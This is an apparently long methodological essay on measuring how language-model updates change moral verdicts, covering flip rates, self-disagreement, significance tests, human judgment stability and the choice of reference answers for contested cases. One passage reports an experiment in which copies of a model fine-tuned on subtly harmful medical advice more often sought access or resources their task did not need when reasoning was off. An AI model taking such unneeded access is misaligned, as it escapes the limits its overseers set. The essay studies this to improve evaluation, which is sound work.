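A model's reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much it reasons. Madur recorded an average of 33 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per answer for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen3.5. At its low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of Huang's requests. Two versions with the same setting may reason by very different amounts, so testers should record the amount of reasoning as well as the setting.

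### Why one answer per model is not enough

Even with the question held fixed, answers vary because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of probabilities. Suppose an unchanged model calls a broken promise acceptable 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. Two single answers differ if one is "acceptable" and the other "wrong", in either order:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

A tester can reduce this noise by asking several times and taking the majority verdict. If a model answers "wrong" 10% of the time, "wrong" wins a majority of five answers only 0.86% of the time, so two majority verdicts differ 1.7% of the time (2 × 0.0086 × 0.9914). Taking the majority helps less when the model's answers are more evenly split.

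| How often the model gives its usual verdict | Two single answers differ | Two majorities of three differ | Two majorities of five differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 26.4% | 18.6% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 45.6% | 43.3% |

When a model splits 60 to 40 on a case, sampling five answers is hardly better than sampling one. It makes more sense to report the split and check whether it differs in the new version.

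This kind of noise can also bias a test suite. Suppose a developer collects cases that the old model got right once and reruns them after every update. If the model gives the right verdict on each case 90% of the time, about 10% will fail on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. These failures will all look like negative flips, because the suite left out the cases the old model got wrong, which could have flipped the other way.

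An overall rate can hide this variation. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran the same flawed engineering problems twice through unchanged models. On one set of 18, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

Testers often try to avoid randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable word. This makes answers more repeatable, but it also means a small shift in probability can reverse the verdict. If the probability of "acceptable" drops from 51% to 49%, the verdict flips, while a drop from 95% to 55% leaves it the same.

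### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli's measurement of the Llama and Qwen updates used the Reliable Change Index, which comes from clinical psychology. Clinicians use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire. Cacioli treats each exam question as the patient and repeated answers as the measurement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask each version every question ten times and record the share of correct answers, p.
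2. Split each set of ten answers randomly into two halves, many times over, and measure how well the halves agree across all the questions. This gives a reliability r, where 1 means perfect agreement.
3. Calculate each version's standard error of measurement, SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r), where SD(p) is the spread of scores across questions. Combine the two as S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).
4. Divide the change by the combined error: RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S.

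A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If measurement error followed a bell curve of the same width for every question, noise alone would pass this threshold about 5% of the time. For the two Llama versions, S was 0.085. A question that fell from nine correct answers in ten to eight has an index of −0.1 / 0.085 = −1.2, so the change is not reliable. A fall from nine to five gives −4.7 and counts as reliable.

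By this standard, 21.3% of the 2,000 questions changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 28.0% between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Cacioli compared the Llama result with single answers at temperature zero. The single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. They also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The 25% is a share of the flagged questions, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of unchanged ones. Single answers flagged about 5% of the questions that had not reliably changed.

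Some of the changes that the index counts as reliable may be noise. It uses one error figure for all questions, although answers vary most on questions that a model gets right about half the time. At S = 0.085, a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions get a question right exactly half the time, their scores out of ten will differ by at least two about 50% of the time, so the index would report a reliable change for about half of these questions when nothing had changed.

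Cacioli checked the totals against chance by randomly reassigning the version labels 1,000 times. Llama's gains and losses and Qwen's gains exceeded what this produced, but Qwen's losses did not. The study covers only two updates to small models, run in a compressed format and at one temperature. More than half of the questions provided little information because both versions got them always right or always wrong.

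For moral cases, the tester can replace the share of correct answers with the share that judge the act wrong, which needs no reference answer. This also captures changes that a majority verdict misses. If a model goes from condemning a broken promise in one answer out of ten to four out of ten, the majority verdict is still "acceptable", but four times as many users who ask about it will hear that they did wrong.

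The single error figure would be a bigger problem because it overstates change in evenly split cases, which moral tests often include deliberately. A tester could instead compare the two versions' answers to each case separately, using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. With ten answers from each version, a unanimous "acceptable" would have to fall to five out of ten to count as a change at the usual 5% level. Smaller shifts need more answers. In a test of 1,000 cases, up to 50 could still count as changed by chance.

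### Comparing a model with itself

Any method for detecting change should find none when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this check a null test. Kaplan asked two small open models, and many retrained copies of them, the same questions twice and compared the two sets of answers. One group of questions tested self-interest, for example whether the model would decline access or resources that its task did not need. By chance, the 95% confidence interval for the difference should exclude zero in about 5% of comparisons, or two of the 40, and it excluded zero in exactly two.

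That test compares overall rates, whose expected difference is zero when the model is unchanged. Flip counts do not have this property, because an unchanged model can still reverse individual verdicts. The proper baseline for churn is self-disagreement, and with two possible verdicts the correction is simple. Let p be the probability that the old model calls a case wrong and q the probability that the new model does:

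churn = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average self-disagreement = [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] / 2

churn − average self-disagreement = (p − q)²

The excess is zero if the probabilities are equal and one if the verdict reverses completely. Averaged over all cases, it measures how far the probabilities moved. Suppose that in the update with 13% churn, the old model disagrees with itself on 6% of cases and the new one on 4%. The average is 5%, which leaves an excess of 8% due to the update. Complete reversals on 8% of the test cases would produce this figure, but so could partial shifts on a larger number of cases.

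Repeated answers from the same day can still underestimate the noise. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o the trolley question on 5 March 2026 and again nine days later, with the same prompt and the same dated version of the model. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%, although it was stable within each session. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter outside the model. A tester who compares stored answers from the old model with fresh ones from the new model could mistake such a change for an effect of the update. Running both versions at the same time reduces this risk, if the old one is still available.

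The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find a change as proof that there was none. Kaplan reports two numbers to guard against this. One is the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, it was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving this minimum requires four times as many questions.

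The other number is an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the measured change. If the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the bound is ±3 points. A developer can say that any change is probably smaller than 3 points, which is more informative than saying the test detected no change.

A bound applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. A copy trained on 75% harmful answers stayed within 3 points of a copy trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but gave the desired self-interest answers 30 points less often when reasoning was off. In a related experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning shrank the gap from 21 points to 5. Part of the effect of reasoning is a ceiling effect, since reasoning brought every copy close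 to a perfect score, but Kaplan argues that a ceiling cannot account for a 30-point gap.

The experiment used deliberately harmful training and did not test ordinary moral verdicts, so it doesn't show how often normal updates have hidden effects. But it shows that a new model can look unchanged with reasoning on and behave quite differently for users who turn reasoning off to save time or money. Tests of moral verdicts should therefore cover both settings.

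### How many cases a test needs

Even if every verdict is steady, the cases are only a sample of the questions people might ask. In the test of 1,000 moral cases, the new model had 90 positive flips and 40 negative ones. McNemar's test shows whether that imbalance could be due to chance. Like the change in accuracy, it depends only on the flips. The version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

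χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two kinds of flip. Here it gives (50 − 1)² / 130 = 18.5. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a value this large would occur about twice in 100,000 tests, so the gain in accuracy is very unlikely to be luck.

With a tenth of the cases and the same rates, there would be nine positive flips and four negative ones. For small counts, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses an exact version of the test, which calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. For a nine-to-four split in 13 tosses, that probability is 27%, so the same five-point gain would be weak evidence of improvement.

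McNemar's test compares the models' accuracy, so it can miss the reversals that flip rates measure. With 200 flips in each direction, it would detect no difference between the models, although 400 verdicts had changed. The test also doesn't show that the update caused the 40 negative flips in the example. Self-disagreement could have produced about 40 flips in each direction, and a real improvement could have added another 50 positive ones.

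The negative flip rate needs its own margin of error. Forty flips in 1,000 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0% to 5.4%. If a test finds no negative flips, the true rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

Zero flips in 300 cases rule out a true flip rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, but the rate could still be just below 1%. When no case flips, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of cases. If the test includes only 50 life-threatening cases and none flips, the true rate for such cases could still be nearly 6%.

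The same reasoning applies to repeated answers on a single case. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models for 21 verdicts on each of 240 short moral stories. They note that even when all 21 agree, the model could still give the other verdict up to 13% of the time.

These limits assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are 50 stories in six wordings each, wordings of the same story will tend to flip together. In Kaplan's data, such overlap multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that level, 300 cases would give about as much information as 100 independent ones, and zero flips would only rule out rates above 3%. Repeating each question does not help. Huang made 1.35 million requests but based the margins of error on the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis.

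### How stable people's moral judgments are

People also change their answers when asked the same moral question again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas.

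Most of these reversals do not look like considered changes of mind. People who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to reverse it again in a third round a week later, whereas people who had settled on a new view should have kept it. People who said they had changed their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

People answered much less consistently on contested cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, repeating some pairs of patients over ten sessions in two weeks. Participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided them. The study's averages and spreads imply that two answers by the same person would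 differ about 1–2% of the time on the agreed pairs and 17–20% on the disputed ones.

The 14% of human judgments that reversed within a week is close to DeepSeek V3's 13.4% on the Reddit posts, but the figures are not directly comparable. The people judged extreme dilemmas and may have remembered their earlier answers, while the models judged everyday conflicts afresh each time. The pattern across cases is easier to compare, and for both people and models, verdicts tend to be least stable where blame is unclear, which is also where a reference answer is hardest to justify. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed no one or everyone changed about half the time when the text changed, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party.

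## Scoring flips when people disagree about the right answer

Contested cases are probably overrepresented among the flips in a moral test, because people and models are both least consistent where blame is unclear. These cases have no agreed reference answer, so a tester has to choose one to calculate a negative flip rate. That choice determines which changes count as losses but doesn't affect the total number of changes.

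### What a reference answer can change

When only two verdicts are possible, churn is the sum of the negative and positive flip rates. If the old and new models give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so there is no flip of either kind. If their verdicts differ, the reference answer matches exactly one of them, so the case is either a negative or a positive flip. Changing the answer key can therefore change how churn divides into negative and positive flips, but not the total.

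When two model versions give opposite verdicts on a case, reversing the reference answer turns a negative flip into a positive one, or vice versa. In a test of *n* cases, changing one negative flip to a positive one lowers NFR by 1/*n* and raises PFR by 1/*n*. The change in accuracy from the old model to the new one rises by 2/*n*, because the old model now has one fewer correct answer and the new model has one more.

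Reversing the reference answer on cases where the two models agree changes neither flip rate, but it does change BTC and BEC. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the tester reverses the answer on 100 of the 760 cases that both models got right. NFR stays at 4%, but BTC falls from 95% to 94.3% and BEC rises from 73.3% to 84%. Srivastava and colleagues defined both measures for a test set with clean labels, and contested cases cannot have clean labels.

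With three or more possible verdicts, some changes are from one wrong answer to another, but the total number of changes still depends only on the models.

### How far contested cases can move the result

The new model in the example changed 130 verdicts, 40 of which are negative flips and 90 positive according to the answer key. Suppose people disagree about the right answer in 200 of the 1,000 cases, including 60 of the 130 with changed verdicts. According to the key, 25 of those 60 are negative flips and 35 are positive. That leaves 15 negative and 55 positive flips in cases where people agree on the right answer.

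| | Key lists the new verdict in all 60 | Original key | Key lists the old verdict in all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFR | 1.5% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| PFR | 11.5% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Change in accuracy | +10 points | +5 points | −2 points |

In general, the limits are

lowest NFR = undisputed negative flips / all cases

highest NFR = (undisputed negative flips + contested flips) / all cases

and for any key in between, the change in accuracy is churn − 2 × NFR.

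The new model scores higher than the old one as long as the key lists the old verdict in fewer than 50 of the 60 contested cases. A count of 50 or more would be unlikely if the cases were unrelated, but contested cases often depend on a shared question. If most of the 60 are about broken promises, a single decision about how strictly to judge promises could decide nearly all of them the same way.

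### Seven possible reference answers

The table applies seven kinds of reference answer to the same two models and the same 130 changes. The old verdict is *a* and the new verdict is *b*.

| Reference answer | What a change from *a* to *b* adds to the negative flips | NFR | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if most people endorse *a* | 4.0% | +5.0 |
| Share of people endorsing each verdict | *q*, the share endorsing *a* | 4.6% | +3.8 |
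| Set of acceptable verdicts | 1 if *a* is in the set and *b* is not | 1.5% | +4.0 |
| One population at a time | 1 if most of that group endorse *a* | 6.5% or 2.5% | 0 or +8.0 |
| Developer's revised specification | 1 if the specification supports *a* | 2.0% | +9.0 |
| Old model's verdicts | always 1 | 13.0% | −13.0 |
| Only cases with near-universal agreement | 1 if nearly everyone endorses *a* | 1.9% | +5.0 |

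The first row assumes that the original answer key came from majority votes. The other rows need further assumptions about who thinks what, given below with each method.

### Majority vote

Using the annotators' majority verdict is simple and easy to explain, and it cancels out individual slips. Its main fault is that it records a narrow majority the same way as a unanimous one. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 moral cases, and any two of them agreed 88.1% of the time. With two possible verdicts, this means about 18% of the cases split two to one. The paper uses the majority answers as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth.

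Annotators agreed much less in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), where three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two chose the same action as right overall about two thirds of the time, so all three agreed on only about half of the dilemmas. Careless reading cannot explain most of this disagreement, because the annotators agreed almost perfectly on which action was best for the person in the story.

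A small panel can also miss the majority view of the people it is meant to represent. If 60% of a population endorse a verdict, a random panel of three will return the other one 35% of the time:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2%

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) estimated how much this kind of luck limits the best attainable score. They collected 32,766 personal stories from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva later used, along with readers' votes on who was in the wrong. The median story had eight votes. They treated the votes as random draws from the community's true opinion of each story, and used the pattern across all stories to estimate what that opinion might be. They then calculated how well an ideal judge would score if it knew the true opinion and always gave the most common verdict.

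The ideal judge would score only 0.707 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. It would score 0.846 on a companion set of simpler cases, in which people chose the less ethical of two short actions. The human baselines were lower, at 0.490 and 0.804 respectively. A new model could therefore move closer to the community's actual views and still produce negative flips on cases where the recorded majority depended on who happened to vote.

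Majority answers can contradict each other. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) use this problem, drawn from the theory of collective choice, to argue against moral answer keys. Suppose three annotators agree that missing a lunch was wrong only if the promise was binding and the excuse was poor.

| | Was the promise binding? | Was the excuse poor? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
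| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator B | yes | no | no |
| Annotator C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority answers are inconsistent when taken together, even though each annotator's own answers are consistent. Any model that reasons consistently must therefore disagree with at least one of the three majority answers. If an update only changes which one it disagrees with, the tester will record one negative flip and one positive flip.

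### Shares of opinion

Instead of picking a winner, a tester can use the whole vote. If a share *q* of people endorse the old verdict and the rest endorse the new one, the change counts as *q* of a negative flip and 1 − *q* of a positive flip:

NFR = sum of *q* over the changed cases / all cases

PFR = sum of (1 − *q*) over the changed cases / all cases

The two rates still add up to churn. This NFR is the average a tester would get by scoring each case against one randomly chosen person. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, applies the same rule to single predictions, so labelling a post hateful counts as partly right and partly wrong.

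The 4.6% in the table is based on a 60 to 40 split of opinion on the contested cases and a 95 to 5 split on the others. The contested flips add 25 × 0.6 + 35 × 0.4 = 29 negative flips, and the undisputed ones add 15 × 0.95 + 55 × 0.05 = 17.

This method avoids a sudden jump in the score when support for a verdict slips from 51% to 49%. But it treats popularity as a degree of correctness. If 30% of people endorse a cruel verdict, abandoning it in a new model counts as 0.3 of a negative flip. The method also prevents any model from getting full marks on a divided case, since a single verdict earns at most 0.6 when opinion splits 60 to 40.

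One response is to compare the spread of a model's repeated answers with the spread of human opinion. The shared task in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) asked systems to predict either the share of annotators choosing each label or the label a particular annotator would choose. For moral cases, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to Scruples with 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments. The dilemmas are new posts from the same forum, retold by a language model so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise them. The study asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged that dilemma.

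The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points in how often they called the conduct acceptable. The gap was small where people agreed but reached about 34 points for GPT models on the most divided dilemmas. On those dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports the same contrast between clear and contested cases when models choose which patient should receive an organ.

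A tester could calculate this gap for both versions to see whether an update narrows it. But narrowing it is a doubtful goal for a model that gives advice, because if the model matched a 60–40 split perfectly, the answer each person got would depend on luck.

Another use of the vote is to give contested cases less weight. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weight each error by

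weight = | log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)) |

Errors can be weighted by how much the annotators agreed, so that an error on a 10–0 case counts about seven times as much as one on a 6–4 case. In a test on toxic online comments, this weighting reduced one classifier's measured error from 5.3% to 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators.

If every contested case in the moral example had a 6–4 vote and every other case a 10–0 vote, the weighted NFR would be 2.2%. Changing the contested answers could only bring it as low as 1.8% or as high as 2.8%. Kang and Mussmann reason that either label is defensible when annotators split 6–4, so the choice between them matters little. That is plausible for a mildly rude comment, but people also disagree about whether to help a dying parent end her life, and that choice matters a great deal. The weighting would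 discount both cases, because the vote margin measures how much people agree and not how much the case matters.

### A set of acceptable verdicts

A tester can also accept more than one verdict per case. A negative flip is then a change from an acceptable verdict to an unacceptable one. Snoswell and colleagues favour this kind of standard. They argue that people in a morally diverse society expect one another to hold reasonable views, not particular ones. In their survey of 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer, but only 10 checked whether verdicts fell within acceptable bounds.

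The weakness is clearest when there are only two possible verdicts. If both are acceptable on a contested case, no change on that case counts as a flip. The example then has 15 negative and 55 positive flips, and neither rate includes the 60 contested changes. The new model might have become stricter in all 60, and a reader who saw only the NFR of 1.5% would not know. The tester should therefore report churn within the acceptable set separately, which is 6% in this example.

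A finer scale makes the method more useful. For a nurse deciding whether to report a colleague's mistake, the acceptable verdicts might be "permissible" and "required", so a change from either to "wrong" would still count as a loss. But someone must decide how much support makes a verdict acceptable. If the cutoff is 20% of people, a verdict with 19% support counts as an error while one with 21% does not.

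### One score per population

Combining everyone's votes can hide that an update suits one group and not another. A tester can instead calculate a separate NFR for each group, using that group's majority verdicts. Suppose most of one group endorse the old verdict in 50 of the 60 contested cases, while most of another endorse it in only 10. Churn is 13% for both groups, but NFR is (15 + 50) / 1,000 = 6.5% by the first group's standards, with no change in accuracy, and 2.5% by the second group's, with accuracy up eight points.

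Separate scores also show whose opinions the tester has measured. All the annotators in Machidon and colleagues' study had a broadly Central European background, and Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

But the tester still has to choose the groups, and members of each group disagree among themselves. Age and gender may not be the right divisions. When Russo and colleagues told models to answer as forum members of particular ages and genders, the results were slightly further from human opinion than those of GPT models without such instructions. Either these traits explain little of the disagreement or the models imitate the groups badly. Deciding whether to release an update that one group would welcome and another would not also requires weighing the groups against each other, which separate scores were supposed to avoid.

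### A developer's written specification

A developer can write down how its models should behave and derive reference answers from that document. Someone is then openly responsible for the answers, and critics can object to a particular passage. The document can also specify when a model should decline to give a verdict, an option missing from a vote between "wrong" and "acceptable". But such documents are general, so people have to interpret them for each case and may disagree. A model can also follow the document perfectly and still give bad verdicts if the document itself is bad.

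Specifications also change. OpenAI, for example, has revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. If a revision comes out between two model versions, the tester has two specifications to score verdicts against.

Suppose the original answer key in the example follows the old specification, and a revision reverses the answer on 30 cases that the old model got right. The new model gives the revised answer on 20 of them, which account for half of the 40 negative flips under the old specification. Scoring against the revised specification turns these 20 into positive flips, so NFR falls to 2% and the accuracy gain rises to nine points.

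On the other 10 cases, both models give the verdict that the developer has abandoned. These cases are not flips under either key, even though they are the ones where the revision failed to take effect. To detect them, the tester also needs the share of revised answers that the new model follows, which is 20 out of 30 here.

### The old model's own verdicts

Using the old model as the reference requires no annotators and no specification. The old model is then right by definition, so NFR equals churn and the new model can only lose accuracy. This is a reasonable way to measure how much an update changed the verdicts, but it cannot show whether they improved.

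Echterhoff and colleagues' argument for consistency applies only where the new model has no better answer to give. Everyone can agree on whether a new answer to an arithmetic problem is better, but people disagree about whether a new verdict on a contested moral case is better.

### Only cases with near-universal agreement

The most cautious option is to leave out contested cases, since few people would object to the remaining reference answers. In the example, this leaves 800 cases, with 15 negative and 55 positive flips, so NFR is 15 / 800 = 1.9%.

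MoralChoice, the dataset that Shaw and colleagues reused, is an example of such a selection. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 generate 1,142 scenarios in which one action was meant to be clearly better. After removing duplicates, they asked three annotators whether that action was clearly better, and kept the 687 scenarios where a majority said it was. This filter is fairly loose, since a scenario that 20% of people would call unclear would still pass about 90% of the time.

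The 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice have no comparable vote. The researchers wrote 100 by hand, used a language model to produce more, and then removed duplicates and incoherent ones. The label "ambiguous" therefore reflects their intent rather than measured disagreement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reused these scenarios but kept only those where annotators agreed that exactly one action broke the rule in question, which doesn't establish that they agreed on which action was right.

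Other datasets allow a stricter selection. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) sorts everyday situations by a score from 0 to 4 that estimates how widely people share a judgment, and treats 3 or more as consensus. A tester who wanted near-universal agreement could use only situations that score 4.

Models sometimes get clear cases wrong. In several of the clear MoralChoice scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the worse action. Some of these scenarios involved games or sports, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon. A new model could still get a clear case wrong that the old model got right, and a test of clear cases would detect this.

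An NFR based only on clear cases cannot detect changes on divisive questions, where training may have a large effect. Scherrer and colleagues found that GPT-4, two Claude models and a Google model had firm and very similar preferences in the ambiguous scenarios. For instance, all four preferred refusing to help a terminally ill mother die. A second group, mostly open models, had very different preferences. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences explains the difference. If so, a later change to that training could reverse many contested verdicts at once.

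For this reason, a tester who leaves contested cases out of the NFR should still report the churn on those cases and which way the verdicts moved. Both can be measured without deciding who is right.

### Whether to score verdicts or reasons

All seven methods score verdicts, but Snoswell and colleagues argue that evaluations of moral competence put too much weight on them. In their view, when reasonable people can disagree about a case, a model's answer matters less than whether it can justify that answer. Good reasons let people predict how the model will respond to new cases and decide when to trust it. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 68 tested verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether a model's verdict actually depended on the reasons it gave.

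The same verdict can rest on different reasons. One case in Machidon and colleagues' test asks whether someone should pay at a toll booth, and the person replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong" as the main reason. An update that changed how a model handles such excuses might leave this verdict unchanged but alter its verdict on another case.

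However, scoring reasons brings back the problem of the reference answer and makes it worse. Machidon and colleagues' annotators agreed on verdicts 88% of the time, but when they judged excuses, any two chose the same main reason only 63% of the time. The overlap between the moral principles two annotators named averaged 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between annotators and models was 0.235, so on this measure the models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from one another.

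As with flips, scores based on written marking schemes can partly reflect the answer key rather than the models. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 human-written criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that 44% of the human marking schemes broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the scores of the same responses by an average of 18.4 points. Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*.

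Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write marking schemes. Those written by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the human schemes, while the same models' ordinary answers had earned only 68% to 72%. A model may therefore leave out a consideration it could have supplied, and a new version's reasoning score could fall just because its answers are shorter.

Good reasons don't guarantee a matching verdict either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The reasoning in 86% of the answers belonged to the top two stages, but some models combined it with choices that the paper assigned to lower stages. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend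 the same choice at any stage, so this is limited evidence of a mismatch. The models' average stage also barely varied between dilemmas, which is more useful for testing updates because a score that hardly moves from one dilemma to another may not move much when a verdict reverses.

The best reply to Snoswell and colleagues is that their own proposal still depends on verdicts. They want a model's verdicts to stay within an acceptable range and to be consistent across similar cases, and testing either requires recording the verdicts. Their objection is strong against treating one disputed answer as the truth, but measuring churn doesn't require treating any answer as correct. A person deciding whether to break a promise has to act one way or the other, so a reversal matters even if both answers have respectable arguments. A tester can count the reversals first, then compare the reasons given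 in those cases and in a sample of cases where the verdict stayed the same.

### What an NFR means with or without a single moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the update in the example has a true NFR, and disagreement only makes it hard to find out. If each contested case has one right answer, the true figure lies somewhere between 1.5% and 7.5%. A majority vote is then a fallible instrument, and a realist can try to correct for its errors. If the key is wrong on a share *e* of the changed cases, and equally often for negative and positive flips, then

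true NFR = (measured NFR − *e* × churn) / (1 − 2*e*)

With *e* at 20%, the measured NFR of 4% becomes (4% − 2.6%) / 0.6, or 2.3%, and the true gain in accuracy is 8.3 points instead of 5. Errors in the key make gains and losses look more equal than they are. But the correction assumes the errors are evenly spread, which is hard to check without knowing the right answers. If the key is wrong mainly about the positive flips, the true NFR is higher than 4%.

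A moral realist can think that some cases have more than one right verdict because the moral facts leave the choice open. For example, both keeping and breaking a minor promise may be permissible. The true reference answer would then be a set containing both choices, and a flip from one to the other between model versions would be neither a gain nor a loss.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only by the standards of some group or outlook. They would regard the separate scores of 6.5% and 2.5% as a complete description. On their view, neither score is the real NFR, just as a building is on the left only from a particular position.

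Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval of breaking promises, rather than describe facts. An expressivist can still choose an answer key, calculate an NFR and defend it. But if another tester used a different key, the expressivist would see a moral disagreement between the testers rather than two measurements of the same quantity. Error theorists hold that all claims that an act is morally wrong are false. For them, no key that lists an act as wrong could be correct, and an NFR could measure only how far a model had moved from what some people believe.

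Snoswell and colleagues' proposal does not depend on settling this dispute. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they say that people who lack access to the moral truth should aim for cooperation, which a realist can accept as easily as a relativist. But a realist would see the range from 1.5% to 7.5% as a measure of ignorance that better arguments might reduce, while a relativist would expect it to remain even if everyone knew all the facts, unless the groups themselves came to agree.

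## Whether the argument from user trust applies to moral advice

BTC needs a reference answer, but the argument for keeping it high is about user trust. People who use a system for long enough learn when they can rely on it, and an update that errs in those cases misleads them. Bansal and colleagues developed this argument for decisions that a person makes with a system's advice. The system recommends an action, the person accepts or overrides it, and the outcome shows whether that choice was right. After many rounds, the person has a mental model of the system, which in its simplest form divides cases into those where they trust it and those where they don't.

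### Local and global compatibility

Let h₁(x) be the old model's recommendation on case x and h₂(x) the new model's. A(x, u) means that u is an appropriate action in case x, and m(x) means that the user trusts the system on x. An update is locally compatible with that user if

for every x: if m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x))

A new model is locally compatible if it is right wherever the user trusts the system and the old model was right. New errors elsewhere don't matter, because the user would not have relied on those answers. For the doctor who trusts her system on elderly patients, a new error about an elderly patient breaks local compatibility, but one about a patient group she always checks herself does not.

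A developer with many users cannot know what each of them trusts. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a globally compatible update, which drops the condition about trust:

for every x: if A(x, h₁(x)), then A(x, h₂(x))

Such an update has no negative flips, so it is locally compatible with every possible user. BTC measures how close an update comes to this standard.

### The sorting game

Bansal and colleagues tested the argument with a web game. They hired online workers to judge whether 150 objects, such as a blue square, were defective, with advice from an AI. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which kinds of objects the AI got wrong, for example all the blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the game compute the correct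 answer, which earned nothing.

Accepting advice makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind, since expected gains and losses are equal at 80% (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). Marvin's overall accuracy began at exactly 80%, so players could make money only by learning where it failed.

At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group got a compatible update, which might leave Marvin wrong only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Another group got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. The compatible update improved the players' results, but the incompatible one made them worse than if there had been no update, because the players had to learn the new error pattern.

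The payoffs help explain this result. For a player who knew the error pattern perfectly, five more right answers per hundred would be worth 0.05 × 4 × 75 = 15 cents over the remaining rounds. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents, so one such mistake cancelled the benefit of the update. With a smaller penalty, the same update could have left players better off.

The researchers deliberately made the update incompatible, but ordinary retraining can be at least as disruptive. They trained a simple classifier to predict hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better overall but was right in only 40% of the cases the first had gotten right.

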